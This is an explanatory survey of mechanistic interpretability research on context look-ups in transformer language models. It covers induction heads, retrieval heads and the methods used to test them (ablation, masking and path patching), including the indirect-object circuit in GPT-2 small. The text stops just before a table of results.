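# Context look-ups in transformer language models: how they are identified and interpreted

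## What a context look-up is and which parts of a transformer carry it out

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Most current models are transformers, neural networks that process all positions of their input in parallel and pass information from earlier positions to later ones. A context look-up is a step in which a transformer finds something at an earlier position and uses it for the current prediction. The term comes from Neo, Cohen and Barez's *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies how GPT-2 and Pythia models come to predict particular words. The paper is a work of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network.

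Look-ups come in three kinds. In the simplest, the model copies a word from earlier in the text. After *Ms Okafor signed first, and the clerk thanked Ms*, the likely next word is *Okafor*. In the second kind, the earlier text triggers a word that does not appear in it. Neo and colleagues give the example *while baseball stadiums can come and*, where the next word is *go*. In the third kind, the model follows a reference. Given *The bell is in box Q, the apple is in box F, and box Q contains the*, the answer, *bell*, is again a word from the text, but the model first has to establish which object goes with *box Q*.

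### From text to a prediction

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that "Ralph" may be a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers.

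Each position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the original embedding. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers at that position. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. Heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another, so every context look-up needs at least one. An MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron", also called a feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons reads one direction of the residual stream, passes the result through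 a function that suppresses weak or negative responses, and writes another direction in proportion to what remains. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes heads as fetching information and MLP layers as combining and enriching it. It adds that a head in layer 3 can draw only on what earlier positions already hold at layer 3, which limits what a look-up can find.

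After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by *e*, about 2.7. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can estimate how much a single head added to a single logit. The estimate is approximate because the model also rescales the vector before each layer reads it.

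### Inside an attention head

At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position *i* with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*. The better the match, the more of *j*'s value enters the result. With $x_i$ for the residual stream at position *i*, and $q_i = W_Q x_i$, $k_j = W_K x_j$ and $v_j = W_V x_j$ for the three vectors,

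$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors, $s_{ij}$ is the match score, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $h_i$ is what the head adds to the stream. The weights sum to one.

Suppose that, at the final *Ms* in the clerk's sentence, the only earlier tokens that matter are *Okafor*, *signed* and *first*, with scores of 2, 0 and 0. Exponentiating gives 7.39, 1 and 1, a total of 9.39, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Suppose also that the head copies the tokens it attends to, writing a vector that would add 4 to a token's logit at a weight of 1. It then adds about 3.1 to the logit of *Okafor* and about 0.4 to each of the other two. The odds of *Okafor* rise roughly 23-fold relative to a word whose logit the head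 doesn't change. If a hundred other tokens, rather than two, had a score of 0, the same match would receive a weight of only 0.07, so a head that works over long texts needs much wider gaps between its scores to give a match a similar weight.

The formula contains two separable operations. The score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, $W_Q^\top W_K$, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit. It determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices act only through the product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. To justify the separation, they imagine running a model built only of attention heads, recording its attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. The second run is a linear function of the tokens.

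The split between where a head attends and what it writes can cause errors. For example, a head might attend from *in* or *at* back to *keep*, helping to complete both *keep … in mind* and *keep … at bay*. Because what it writes depends only on *keep*, it makes both *mind* and *bay* more likely after either preposition, and so also raises the probability of *keep … in bay*. Elhage and colleagues found errors of this type throughout the one-layer models whose weights they examined.

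Those were toy models, with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. The algebra of a head also applies to a full-size model, but the head's matrices mostly can't be read as a table of words, because after a few layers the residual stream at a position holds much more than the token there.

### Finding in the text and recalling from the weights

A model can also answer from what it learned in training. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an MLP layer has nearly the same form as an attention head. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

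$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n f(x \cdot k_n)\, v_n ,$$

where $k_n$ and $v_n$ are the input and output weights of neuron *n* and *f* is the function that suppresses weak responses. Each neuron pairs a key with a value, just as each position does for a head. The difference that matters is where the pairs come from. A head computes its keys and values afresh from the text in front of the model. An MLP layer has the same ones for every text, because training fixed them.

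Geva and colleagues tested whether such keys respond to recognisable patterns by sampling ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model and collecting the 25 training passages to which each neuron responded most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for each of the 160 neurons. One neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes", another to passages about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token a value promoted most matched the actual next word of its neuron's top passage for up to 3.5% of neurons, thousands of times the rate expected by chance. Single neurons also seldom determine a layer's prediction. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

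This is one reason many researchers prefer to work with features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that responds to one recognisable property, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Models seem to hold more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap, so that a single neuron takes part in many features. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activations using only a few directions at a time from a very large set. Researchers still dispute whether it recovers the model's own features, as Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found little difference between such features and plain neurons. On one test with the model Gemma-2-2B, which measures how well a few units predict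 a known property of the text, autoencoder features scored 0.85 and neurons 0.83. But the test is lenient, since a model with random, untrained weights scored 0.80.

The most detailed case of recall itself comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which traced how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, names the sport an athlete plays. The team studied 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model already gave correctly, using two kinds of intervention. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or a substitute, such as its average over many prompts, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input, in this case a prompt about someone who plays a different sport. If the prediction moves towards the other sport, the replaced activation was carrying information about the sport.

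In the model's first two layers, attention heads gathered the parts of the athlete's name at its last token. The next five MLP layers turned the combined name into a representation from which a simple linear classifier could read the sport, with about 90% accuracy by layer 6. Ablating the attention layers during this stage did little harm. The rest of the prompt also mattered little, since the team could read off the sport when the prompt contained only the name. The team labelled this stage "lookup", although it retrieves information from the weights rather than from the context.

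Deleting the context is a good rough test for distinguishing a context look-up from recall of something learned in training. If the model still gives the same answer, that answer came from training. A model could not have learned what is in box Q during training, so it has to get that answer from the context.

However, one prediction can use both. In the athlete prompts, the sport became available at the athlete's name, but the model had to state it several tokens later. A few heads in later layers, mainly one in layer 16, attended from the end of the prompt to the name and carried the sport forward. This is a context look-up that retrieves a fact the text never states. When the team replaced all the computation from layer 16 onwards with a classifier made from the layer 16 head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

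Attention heads also select information as they move it. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which studied factual recall more generally, replacing the subject's representation with an early-layer version cut the rate at which attention extracted the right attribute by up to half, so extraction depends on what the MLP layers have prepared. But where extraction succeeded, the attribute ranked first in the attention layer's output and only about 1,000th, on average, in the representation it came from, so the OV circuits must have singled it out. The work is divided differently in the *come and go* example, where heads respond to the phrase and the word *go* comes from the output weights of an MLP neuron, which Neo and colleagues call a next-token neuron.

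### What an attention pattern leaves out

A head's attention weights on a given text are easy to plot, but they don't reliably show what the model used, because a token's contribution also depends on the length of the vector the head writes for it. Suppose the weights in the worked example are still 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, but the vector for *Okafor* has length 0.1 and the one for *signed* has length 10. *Okafor* then contributes about 0.08 and *signed* about 1.1, which is more than ten times as much despite its smaller attention weight.

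Real models show this pattern. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both factors in BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. BERT gives very large weights to its separator tokens, which mark where a passage ends, and this had puzzled earlier researchers. The separators' vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were larger (rank correlation −0.69), so the separators contributed little. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports the reverse in GPT-2, where tokens that get little attention can have very long value vectors.

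In large generative models the discrepancy is greatest at the first token, which is usually a marker that begins every text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that Llama 405B puts almost 80% of its attention there in a typical prompt. Such a position is called an attention sink. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head that finds no relevant token must still attend somewhere, and attending to a position with a tiny value vector adds little to its output. One first-layer head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the preceding token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that, across several models, the sink's value vector is three to ten times shorter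 than a typical one in the same head. Heads that are carrying out a look-up also keep some of their attention on the sink. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes heads that pick out the matching entries in a prompt, and the sharpest of them left 34–36% of their attention on the sink in Qwen models and 42–45% in Llama.

Not every sink is idle. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds in vision transformers, which process images. One kind had near-zero values and wrote almost nothing, while the other had values of ordinary length and wrote the same vector to every position. The two look alike in a plot of attention, but setting the sink's value to zero barely changed the model's output for the first kind and clearly changed it for the second. These results don't show how common each kind is in language models.

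An older dispute is about whether attention can explain a prediction at all. Jain and Wallace (2019) showed in *Attention is not Explanation* that one can often shuffle a trained text classifier's attention weights, or find radically different ones, and get nearly the same output. In one example, the classifier rated a film review just as negative when the attention moved from *waste* to *was*. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that these alternative weights were set by hand for each text, separately from the network that normally computes them, and that nobody had shown a trained model would produce them. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not refute the first.

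In reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to give the same predictions with different attention, and the resulting weights were less extreme. When they used those weights to guide a simpler classifier of film reviews, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.91 with the original weights. On some of the other data sets, uniform attention did about as well as learned attention, so those data sets can't settle the matter. They accepted Jain and Wallace's other result, that attention agrees only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. Both teams worked with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads word by word and here had a single attention layer, so we can infer little from their results about a transformer with hundreds of heads.

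The doubt did carry over. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), it helped move researchers from looking at attention patterns to changing heads and measuring the result. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights directly in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two small Llama models. They raised the attention that articles, prepositions and punctuation receive, by 16–24% where they measured it. Prediction did not improve. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama showed no effect, the larger Llama showed signs of harm, and the gains and losses in OPT cancelled out. The intervention was blunt, adding the same bonus in every head and layer. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the extra attention only at a distance of five tokens, whereas the null results come from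 distances of 40 to 90.

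## Look-ups that copy a token from the context

To complete *Ms Okafor signed first, and the clerk thanked Ms*, a model has to attend from the last *Ms* to *Okafor*. A single head could learn to attend from *Ms* to anything that looks like a surname. But if the text contains several surnames, it can't pick out the one that followed *Ms* earlier, because a match score depends only on the two positions it compares, and the embedding of *Okafor* holds no information about the word before it. Transformers solve this by combining two heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism from the weights of a two-layer toy model and called the later head an induction head.

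### How two heads repeat a sequence

Write A for *Ms* and B for *Okafor*, so that the text has the form A B … A.

1. At B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back, to A. It writes A's identity into the residual stream at B, in directions separate from those that hold B's own embedding.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes its query from A. Its key matrix reads the directions that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at B represents A. Query and key match, and the head attends to B.
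3. The induction head's OV circuit copies B, which raises B's logit.

The procedure works for any A and B because step 2 does not depend on which token B is, and step 3 depends only on that. An induction head can therefore repeat a pair of tokens that never occurred together in training, whereas a one-layer model can complete *keep … in mind* only because training stored those particular words in its weights.

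Other wirings can produce the same behaviour. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report evidence of one in GPT-2. In this wiring, the earlier head attends from the second A back to the first A and copies that token's position. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends there. Some induction heads match several preceding tokens at once instead of a single identical token, and others match on a shared property such as rhyme.

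In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis and his team at Redwood Research tested how well the simple description fits two-layer models built only of attention heads. They replaced a head's real attention weights with idealised ones and measured how much of the head's benefit remained, where the benefit is the reduction in loss (the model's prediction error) compared with removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one position back preserved 99% of the benefit. For the induction head, attending only to exact A B … A matches and to the first token preserved about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens preserved another 10%. Even in a model this small, about a quarter of the induction head's benefit came from attention outside these patterns.

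### Scoring heads on random text

Researchers can't easily read such a mechanism from the weights of a large model with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by two behaviours on repeated sequences of random tokens. Because the tokens are random, a head can't succeed by relying on which words tend to go together.

The first behaviour is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The team generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and measured how much attention each token paid to the tokens that had followed it in earlier repeats. A score near 1 means that almost all of the head's attention goes to those tokens. The second behaviour is copying. The team passed the head's output through the unembedding matrix, kept only the logits that it raised above the average, and calculated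 how much of the increase went to the attended token. They rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. The prefix-matching score tests the head's QK circuit, and the copying score tests its OV circuit. A third score, the average attention to the immediately preceding position, identifies previous-token heads.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found that heads 2.2 and 4.11 in GPT-2 small had the highest previous-token scores (the first number is the layer), and that heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest induction scores. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that only about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, a larger model, have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more, though some reach 0.98.

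The copying score distinguishes heads less clearly than the prefix-matching score does. When Bansal and colleagues (2023) removed heads in ascending order of copying score, a model's total capacity to copy fell almost linearly from the first removals. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) takes this to mean that nearly every head copies to some extent, and so uses only prefix matching to identify induction heads.

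Heads with high prefix-matching scores can do more than repeat text. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 13-billion-parameter model with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and a copying score of only 0.20. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the earlier word whose translation was due next. They tested another head, with a prefix-matching score of 0.94 and a copying score of 0.69, on lines such as *April frog: 0* and *blue cherry: 3*, where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same kind of pairing.

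A low prefix-matching score does not rule out copying either. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained with a penalty on prefix matching. At two penalty strengths, the scores fell but the models still learned to repeat random sequences. They read the information from positions next to the ones used to compute the score, presumably because other heads had moved it there.

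### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context. Olsson and colleagues call this improvement in-context learning, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They propose that induction heads account for most of it. Other researchers often use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.

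Across 34 models, the improvement appeared abruptly and early. It was under 0.15 nats before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. An advantage of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability, on a geometric average.) Induction heads formed in the same window. Only the single-layer models, which can't form induction heads, lacked the jump. On the first page of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing *Dursleys*, which recurs. They also became worse at predicting *Mrs Potter* after two instances of *Mrs Dursley*, as one would expect from a head that repeats whatever followed the previous occurrence of a token.

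All of this evidence is correlational, and Olsson and colleagues point out a confound. A model may first learn to combine heads across layers during this window, which would produce induction heads and other multi-head mechanisms at the same time. Those other mechanisms might account for much of the in-context learning. The timing is also less exact for the large models, since the team had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each.

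Two experiments go further. In one, the team changed the architecture so that a single head could do what normally takes two. Each head's key at position *j* became a blend of the keys at *j* and at the position before it,

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. A key can then represent the previous token without help from an earlier layer. With this change one-layer models did show the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier. That supports a causal link, but mainly for small models, where the change makes the most difference.

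In the other experiment, the team ablated heads directly. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLP layers, the ablations showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but the team considered the results only suggestive on whether these heads account for most of it. MLP layers can combine the outputs of several heads, so the effect of removing one head no longer equals its contribution. The ablations also held later heads' attention weights fixed, so they couldn't measure a previous-token head's main contribution, which is to guide where the induction head attends.

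The 2022 work ran no ablations on its full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, because doing so was too expensive. For those models, the evidence comes from timing, individual heads like the translating one, and analogy with small models. Later papers sometimes leave out this limitation. For example, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* credits the 2022 work with showing that ablating induction heads removes most in-context learning, but doesn't mention that this was shown only for small models.

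### Retrieval heads in long inputs

An induction head finds the token to copy by matching recent text to earlier text. But a question about a fact in a 100-page document may be worded nothing like the text just before the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy the needed passage in such cases, and called them retrieval heads.

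They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and then asks about it. One needle recommended an activity for visitors to San Francisco, which was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out. As the model answers, a head gets credit for a token if the position it attends to most lies inside the needle and holds the same token that the model is producing. With *N* for the tokens of the needle and $g_h$ for those that head *h* copies in this sense,

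$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|N|}.$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The team averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. In each of the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral models tested, about 3–6% of heads qualified. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5.

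The score has two weaknesses. First, it depends only on where a head attends and what the whole model produces, so it leaves out what the head itself writes, as a plot of attention weights does. Second, it doesn't separate retrieval heads from induction heads very well. Once the model has produced *eat a*, an induction head that matches two preceding tokens will attend to *sandwich* in the needle, and this will count toward its score. Only the first few tokens of the answer clearly require a head to find the needle from the question.

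Ablating the heads, which these papers call masking, addresses the first weakness. When Wu and colleagues masked the 20 highest-scoring heads in a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long texts, accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 94.7% when they masked 20 random heads. Masking more than 50 retrieval heads, or about 5% of all heads, pushed accuracy below 50%. With the strongest heads masked, the model recovered only part of the needle, such as the park but not the sandwich, and as more were masked it made up an answer, such as going to the beach.

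The effect also appeared when Mistral 7B answered questions about news articles too recent for it to have learned their facts in training. Masking 50 retrieval heads cut its score by 9.2% and masking 100 cut it by 23.1%, while masking random heads made no significant difference. Wu and colleagues also report that masking retrieval heads lowers scores when a model reasons step by step but not when it answers at once, and they infer that direct answers come from knowledge in the weights. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems and one of their three tests, can't support this. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model scored under 3% on it whichever heads they masked, so masking could hardly lower the score. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model's score without step-by-step reasoning was above 50% and stayed roughly level under masking.

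### Masking experiments in 2026

Wu's method requires the model to generate an answer token by token. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used a measure that needs only one pass through the model. It records how often a head, at the position where the answer begins, attends most strongly to any token in the needle. The needle was a sentence giving a secret passphrase of five random characters, placed inside text from public-domain books. Bayram tested four models of 7–8 billion parameters on the same samples, discarding any that exceeded one or more of the models' length limits. With the same threshold of 0.1, the measure selected 42 heads in Llama 2, 47 in Llama 3.1, 59 in Qwen2.5 and 87 in OLMo-2, which is between 4% and 9% of each model's heads.

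Masking the 87 heads in OLMo-2 reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. Bayram found the same contrast in Qwen2.5. The result is clearer than Wu's, but the task is narrower. The answer must match a random string exactly, so a model that recovers four of the five characters scores zero.

Neither measure requires the evidence to be text, but Wu's requires the answer to repeat a token from the input. That fails when the evidence is a photograph or a chart. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, studied models that read text and images together, and scored heads by the attention they pay to the evidence while reading the question. With *q* for the question's tokens, *G* for the positions of the evidence and $a^h_{tj}$ for head *h*'s attention weight from *t* to *j*, the score is

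$$S_h = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q} \sum_{j \in G} a^h_{tj}.$$

Some heads attend to certain positions whatever the question is. To correct for this, the team replaced the question with "N/A", calculated the score again and subtracted the result from the original score. They did this for six models at five input lengths, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 120 tests for each combination of task and length.

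The main masking experiment switched off the top 5% of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, 58 in all, by setting their attention weights to zero. Retrieval failed severely for both text and images, at every length and depth. The 5% figure is a compromise, because masking the top 1% left much of the model's retrieval ability intact, while masking the top 10% damaged its language in general, making it repeat itself until it ran out of space.

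Three controls help to show what the 58 heads were doing. Masking 58 random heads did far less harm. Masking random heads from the same layers as the detected ones also did far less harm, so more sensitive layers alone don't explain the difference. The most informative control left the detected heads running but blocked their attention from the question and answer tokens to the evidence. Retrieval still deteriorated substantially, which means that much of the damage came from losing access to the evidence rather than from losing the heads' other functions. Masking the heads only while the model wrote its answer did much less harm than masking them throughout, so part of the look-up must happen while the model is reading the prompt.

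The team then tested whether heads detected at one length matter at another. When they masked the heads found at 8K on inputs of 100K to 131K tokens, accuracy fell to 9.1% for text and 0.0% for images. When they masked the heads found at 128K on inputs of 8K to 35K, accuracy fell to 0.0% for both. The image scores are below chance, because the model chooses among candidate pictures in that task and should sometimes guess correctly even if it cannot find the evidence. A score of zero suggests that the model often failed to choose at all, perhaps because it declared the evidence missing, as the team observed in some of its outputs.

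Masking random heads did more harm on realistic material. On questions about long documents, masking the detected heads from all the retrieval tasks cut Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 48.2% to 5.7%, while masking random heads cut it to 32.2%. On questions about slide decks, the score was 71.2% with no masking, 8.9% with the detected heads masked and 52.6% with random heads masked. Masking the detected heads still did much more damage, but masking random heads produced roughly a third of that drop on documents and more than a quarter of it on slides.

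### What the name "retrieval head" claims

In a paper, the term "retrieval head" may mean that the head passes a threshold on some score, that retrieval depends on it, or that retrieval is its fixed function, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

If the name only reports a score, it is true by definition, but the choice of score then matters. Bayram compared the one-pass measure with a stricter one, which tracks attention from each token of the correct answer back to the needle. Of the heads selected by at least one measure, only 22% in Qwen2.5 and 47% in OLMo-2 were selected by both. Since the two lists are equally long, they share about 36% and 64% of their heads. A head that finds the needle and a head that copies the needle's next token could both be useful, but the two measures would rank them differently. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and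 Re-ranking* (2025), from which Li and colleagues adapted their score, similarly objects that Wu's measure can miss heads that retrieve by meaning rather than by literal copying.

The number of retrieval heads depends just as much on researchers' choices. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats the threshold as an adjustable setting, and Bayram's count for OLMo-2 ranged from 81 to 95 depending on the input lengths. Even the share of about 5%, which Wu and colleagues found to be stable across models, depends on the architecture. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models that differed only in how they divided the same attention parameters among heads. By Wu's score and threshold, their smallest models had on average 7.0, 8.3 and 6.3 retrieval heads out of 96, 48 and 24 eligible heads, respectively.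 The share thus rose from about 7% to about 26%, while the count changed little. A model may need a certain number of retrieval heads for a task, regardless of how many other heads it has.

The causal claim is much better supported, at least for whole groups of heads. In every experiment above, masking the detected group did far more damage than masking a random group of comparable size. Bayram also tested specific dimensions within the heads. The models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with position, faster for some pairs than for others. Zeroing the 32 slowest-rotating of 128 dimensions in the retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%. Zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%, and zeroing the slow ones in other heads of the same layers had no effect. Slow rotations are the ones that still distinguish positions far apart,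 so one would expect this damage if the heads search over long distances.

These results don't establish that every head in the group matters. A group of 58 may include some heads that do nothing for retrieval, and testing them one at a time wouldn't settle this, because other heads can compensate for the masked one. Wu and colleagues saw something like this when they masked the model's strongest heads and it still retrieved part of the needle. Masking also can't show that a list is complete, since a look-up can fail when only some of the heads it needs are masked.

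The evidence is weakest for the claim that each retrieval head has a fixed function. Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in the long-text Llama 2 that copied at least one token of the needle in every test, and 36 in a Yi model. Most retrieval heads were more selective, with some responding only to *eating a sandwich* and others only to *in Dolores Park*. When the model made up an answer, the retrieval heads attended mainly to the first token of the input, the attention sink. Stability across training suggests a lasting role, although a head can keep one role through training and still have others. Of the 58 text-retrieval heads that Li and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were already in the top 5% of the text-only model from which it was built. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao et al., 2025) likewise reports a high overlap between the retrieval heads that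 models learn from artificial data and from real data.

Many of the heads that find text also find images, so their function can't be copying a token. Across the six models, the top 5% of heads for text and the top 5% for images shared 51% of their members on average, compared with 5% expected by chance. Turning the text needle into a picture of the same words raised the overlap with the ordinary text heads to 79%. So which heads take part depends more on what the evidence is about than on its form.

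The lists also change with context length. On average, 71% of the text heads and 60% of the image heads found at 8K were still on the list at 128K, yet masking either list broke retrieval at the other length. The shared heads may account for nearly all of the retrieval, with the rest barely passing the threshold at one length. Or the rest may contribute to retrieval at one length and do something else at the other. Masking only the shared heads, and then only the others, would distinguish these possibilities.

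## How removal and replacement experiments test a look-up

The masking experiments on retrieval heads show that a model needs those heads, but other interventions are needed to show what information the heads carry and which later components use it. Researchers developed several of these interventions on one small task, indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. Given *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*, the model predicts *Mary*. *Interpretability in the Wild* traces this look-up to 26 heads, and researchers still use the result to test new methods.

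### What each intervention can establish

Ablation removes a component's output to test whether the model needs it. If the prediction gets worse, the model depended on that output in some way. The component may have favoured *Mary* over *John*, or it may only have supplied a constant that later layers rely on.

Activation patching distinguishes these cases by copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another. A constant is the same in both runs, so copying it changes nothing, and only information that differs between the inputs can affect the prediction.

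The direction of copying also affects the result. Suppose two heads both carry the name *Mary*, and either one is enough for the model to answer correctly. Corrupting one head in a normal run does no harm, because the other still works, but restoring one head in a corrupted run repairs the answer.

Neither intervention identifies the route, since a head's effect on the prediction may pass through any number of later heads. Path patching tests a single connection, from a sending head to a receiver. The receiver can be the final logits, or the query, key or value input of a later head. The procedure, which *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced, has four steps:

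1. Run the model on the original input and on a comparison input, and store all the activations.
2. Run the original input again, but give the sending head its output from the comparison run. Hold every other head at its original output, and let the MLP layers recompute.
3. Record what the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original input once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the change in the logits.

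In step 2, the sending head can affect the receiver only directly or through MLP layers, because no other head's output can change. A large change in step 4 means that the receiver uses the sending head's output.

### The indirect object circuit

The team behind the circuit, mostly at Redwood Research, measured how strongly GPT-2 small prefers the right name by subtracting the logit of *John* from the logit of *Mary*. Across 100,000 sentences with different names, places and objects, this difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. For the comparison input, they used three unrelated names, as in *When Anna and Peter went to the store, Laura gave a drink to*. The next word should still be a name, but no name occurs twice, so nothing marks one of them as the answer.

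The team then worked backwards from the logits. Each class of heads they found became the receiver in the next search.

| Class | Heads | Receiver that exposed it | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Logits | Attend from the last position to *Mary* and copy it |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Logits, with the opposite sign | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Queries of the name movers | Attend to the second *John* and turn the name movers away from *John* |
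| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Values or keys of the S-inhibition heads | Attend from the second *John* to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Values or keys of the S-inhibition heads | Attend from the second *John* to the token after the first |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Keys of the induction heads | Copy *John*'s identity to the next position |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Logits, after removal of the name movers | Take over from the name movers |

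Path patching finds influential heads but doesn't show what they do, so the team tested each class further. For the name movers, they took the early representation of a name, passed it through the head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix, and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they patched all four connections to the name movers' queries at once. The name movers then attended more to the first *John* and less to *Mary*.

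Here the induction heads help to indicate where the first *John* was, instead of copying the token they attend to, as they usually do. The team did not work out how the heads do this.

The team also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. The team inserted sentences such as *Mary had a good day* before the last clause, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentences mentioned *John* again instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause.

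### How the comparison input fixes the question

A patching experiment can detect only what differs between its two inputs. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025), which describes a faster version of path patching, gives a different comparison input for the same task. This input replaces only the second *John*, as in *When John and Mary went to the store, Alex bought a drink for*. Everything before *Alex* is identical in the two inputs, and GPT-2 reads only from left to right, so patching any component at those earlier positions changes nothing. Patching with this pair therefore can't detect the previous-token heads' work at the word after the first *John*, although patching with three new names can.

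Well-chosen inputs can also separate two kinds of information in the same heads. The S-inhibition heads might send the repeated name (avoid *John*) or its position (avoid the name that came second). To find out, the *Interpretability in the Wild* team patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. New names in the same order preserve only the position signal. Swapping *Mary* and the first *John* reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name alone. Making *Mary* the one who gives the drink reverses both. The resulting logit differences were:

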